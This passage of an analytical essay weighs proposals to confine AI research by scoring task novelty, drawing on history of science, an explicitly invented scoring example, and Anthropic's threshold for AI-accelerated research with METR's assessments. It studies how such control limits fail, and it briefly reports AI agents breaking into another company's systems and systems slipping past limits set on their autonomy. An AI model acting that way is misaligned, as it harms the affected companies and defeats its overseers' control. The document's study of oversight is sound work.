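Kuhn's question "revolutionary for whom?" makes sorting harder, because people in one field may use results from another. In the 1960s Hans Suess checked radiocarbon dates against the rings of very old pine trees and found that many of the dates were too recent. This refined a technique for chemists, but it also showed archaeologists that some stone tombs in western Europe were older than the Egyptian pyramids, which undermined the theory that the skill of building such tombs had spread from the eastern Mediterranean. A reviewer who consulted only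 chemists would have called the work routine. Even a cautious reviewer could not reliably refuse every project that might be revolutionary for some community, because nobody can list every community that a result may reach. Refusing all such projects may also be too strict, since the archaeologists' surprise does not mean that Suess had to plan anything unusual.

If theory, experiments and instruments change at different times, as Galison argues, reviewers need to decide which of them to score. An AI might leave a field's theory untouched while designing a new instrument, as Wilson did when he developed the cloud chamber. A reviewer who looked only for new theories would find no reason to stop it, although building an instrument can involve far more action in the world than rewriting a theory. But because the three can change separately, reviewers could let an AI change only one at a time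 and use the parts that people already trust to check the result.

Late recognition is the strongest objection to sorting tasks beforehand. Nobody had a reason to refuse Bohr's plan to correct Darwin's calculation, but he reached his new model of the atom in several steps. In one of them he added a rule that contradicted accepted mechanics, and a colleague reading his notes could have seen the contradiction long before anyone knew whether physicists would accept the rule. Reviewers would therefore do better to check each step of a project as well as its plan. They would need to see the working notes, because published papers can hide how much a scientist is questioning, as Faraday's did. Reviewing projects this way is slower than approving a list of safe topics.

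Toulmin challenges the link between new frameworks and dangerous planning. Bohr's atom and the Devonian controversy suggest that the same process can lead either to a solved puzzle or to a new framework. If so, sorting research by its outcome does not separate safe work from unsafe work. But both cases concern people, who have goals of their own whatever they are working on, so the cases weaken the assumption that the link holds for AI without refuting it.

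### Limits without a natural boundary

Defenders of the proposal can reply that many useful limits apply to quantities with no natural boundary. Nothing special happens to a car at 50 kilometres an hour, but a speed limit there still makes sense. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car needs 44 per cent more road to brake from 60 than from 50. Drivers can also read their speed before anyone gets hurt, and the instrument's errors are on the safe side. Under the United Nations rule that European countries apply, a speedometer must never show less than the true speed *v*, and may show at most

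*v*/10 + 4

kilometres an hour too much. A driver who is really doing 50 may see anything from 50 to 59.

A graded version of the confinement proposal would need similar advantages:

- Risk has to rise with novelty.
- Reviewers need a score before the work begins, or at least before each step.
- They have to know how wrong the score can be.
- They have to set the limit far enough below the danger to allow for that error.

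Novelty compares badly with speed on all four counts. Whether risk rises with novelty is in dispute, and citation scores arrive years too late. Experts could score a plan in advance, but nobody seems to know how often or by how much they would be wrong, so they could not choose a margin for error.

### An invented scale

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that reviewers score every task for novelty from 0 to 10. Tasks become dangerous above 7, and a score is never wrong by more than 1.5. None of these numbers comes from a real measurement. A task that scores 5.5 could then have a true novelty of 7, so the highest safe limit is

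7 − 1.5 = 5.5.

This limit would exclude some safe tasks. If 1,000 possible tasks had their true novelty spread evenly over the scale, and the errors were spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, reviewers would refuse all 300 dangerous tasks. They would allow 550 of the 700 safe ones and refuse the other 150, whose scores would be above 5.5. With an exact score, they could allow all 700.

The limit fails if the error is larger than the reviewers think. If scores can be wrong by 3, tasks with a true novelty of up to 8.5 can pass, and on the same assumptions about 19 dangerous tasks would pass. Reviewers who knew about the larger error would have to lower the limit to 4 and refuse 300 safe tasks.

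Small steps can also add up. If an AI completes four tasks that each move a field's framework by 2 points in the same direction, the field ends up 8 points from where it started, even though every task is well below the limit. Andersen, Barker and Chen described how naturalists could reach an incompatible classification of birds through a series of similarly small changes.

Reviewers could guard against this by scoring the total distance from a fixed starting point. They should score it directly instead of adding the four separate scores, because four errors of 1.5 could add up to 6. But if the starting point never moved, ordinary progress would eventually use up the allowance and reviewers would have to refuse everything. They would need to move the starting point forward occasionally, presumably after people had understood and checked the earlier work.

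The limit fails most completely if danger depends on *autonomy*, meaning how freely a system chooses its goals and methods, and is unrelated to novelty. Suppose the 1,000 tasks are also spread evenly over an autonomy scale from 0 to 10, and only those above 7 are dangerous. The reviewers still allow 550 tasks, but about 165 of these are now dangerous, which is 30 per cent, the same proportion as among all the tasks. About 315 of the 450 tasks they refuse are harmless. Refusing 450 tasks at random would work just as well, and measuring novelty better would not help.

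### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic already uses a threshold on a continuous quantity, though that quantity is the pace of AI progress rather than novelty. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which describes how the company plans to manage catastrophic risks from its models, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a company can meet this threshold by making two years' worth of normal progress in one year, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

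There is no natural boundary at a factor of two, but doubling the pace of progress is a large change because progress compounds. Anthropic once estimated that the effective computing power behind the best models, including software improvements, had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years of such growth in one year would multiply that computing power by 35 × 35, or more than a thousand.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the pace at which capabilities improve, not in the productivity of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the difference matters. Suppose that progress normally comes in equal parts from more computing power and better software. If AI speeds up only the software, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra also assumes that researchers'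 labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiments).

Tripling software progress with the same experiments would then take nine times the labour. Cotra's own estimate is between four and nine times at first, and perhaps ten by now, because researchers use up the easy improvements sooner. A company that set its threshold at doubled productivity would have reached it much earlier.

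Measurements of the pace are uncertain too. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The true figure could therefore have been well below or well above the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

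The measurements were so close to the threshold that people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed it. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators thought that the July models might already have crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the October findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

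On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner), not on what it had observed from current models. The policy permits this because the threshold applies when the company either observes or expects the doubling.

Acting on an expectation can provide a safety margin, because benchmarks record faster progress only after the research behind it is done. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had failed in the past to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But the margin depends on the quality of the forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic has not published enough of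 its own forecasts for outsiders to judge them.

Anthropic had trouble with an explicit margin too. An earlier version of its policy included a sixfold safety buffer in the scale of its models. In 2024 the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. This is like setting a limit on the invented scale without knowing the figure of 1.5.

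The error may also be growing. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had to rely on more subjective assessments than it would like to rule out an older threshold, for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

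The danger might also begin before AI reaches the line. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A precise measurement of full automation would not have given warning of such a speed-up.

Anthropic's threshold shows that a company can define a line on a continuum and act on it before the measurements are conclusive. It is weaker evidence that such a line constrains anyone. After crossing it, Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications. Its policy calls for more monitoring, security research and risk reports, but Anthropic has not committed to following the stricter recommendations it makes for the whole industry unless others do.

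### Refuted, costlier or misdirected

The strongest case that the continuum refutes the confinement proposal applies to a version that promises a guarantee. Suppose reviewers would have given Bohr's correction a score of 1, and that the work it led to deserved a 9. A score can then be too low by 8, and the highest safe limit is

7 − 8 = −1,

so reviewers could not allow any task at all. But this problem comes from the unpredictability of research, not from the lack of a sharp line. If every project were either entirely routine or entirely revolutionary, Bohr's reviewers would still have put his plan in the wrong category. Defenders of the proposal can also give up the guarantee. Kuhn thought that most normal research never threatens its framework, and reviewers who check each step could catch some of the exceptions.

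A better-supported conclusion is that the continuum makes confinement more burdensome. Reviewers have to leave a margin, which means refusing some harmless work. They also have to consult several fields, follow projects while they are under way and track how small changes accumulate. The burden would be light for a search that extends a known technique, such as the search for elliptic curves of higher rank, because its score would be far below any sensible limit. It would be much heavier for a conjecture that nobody knows how to prove. Such problems may include much of what people most want AI to solve. Still, confinement could be worth the burden if it made AI much safer.

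The argument that novelty is the wrong variable to limit starts with doubts that limiting it would help. Such a limit would have allowed Cavendish's carefully planned experiment but not Einstein's theory, and it would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems.

A dispute about how to slow AI development raises a similar problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text during pretraining, the stage in which it learns to do so. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models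 learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while making its models much more capable. Pachocki wanted to combine the loss with other measurements, and reviewers of research would likewise need more than a score for novelty.

Autonomy has no sharper boundary than novelty. As Ngo argued, planning is a matter of degree. If every limit needed a sharp line, a limit on autonomy would fail too. But developers can set parts of a system's autonomy in advance, for example by giving it four hours, a fixed budget and no internet connection, without having to predict what it will discover. The system may still find a way around these restrictions, but reviewers at least know what they have allowed.

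Novelty may still be a useful warning sign. Yudkowsky suspected that a system able to abandon the assumptions of its field might also start to reason about people and itself. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this connection is, but if he is right, danger depends on both novelty and autonomy, and reviewers should give a system less freedom as its task becomes more unusual. Only a few historical comparisons and one recent break-in support making autonomy the main variable. The case for restricting novelty is even weaker, because it rests mainly on a theoretical argument.
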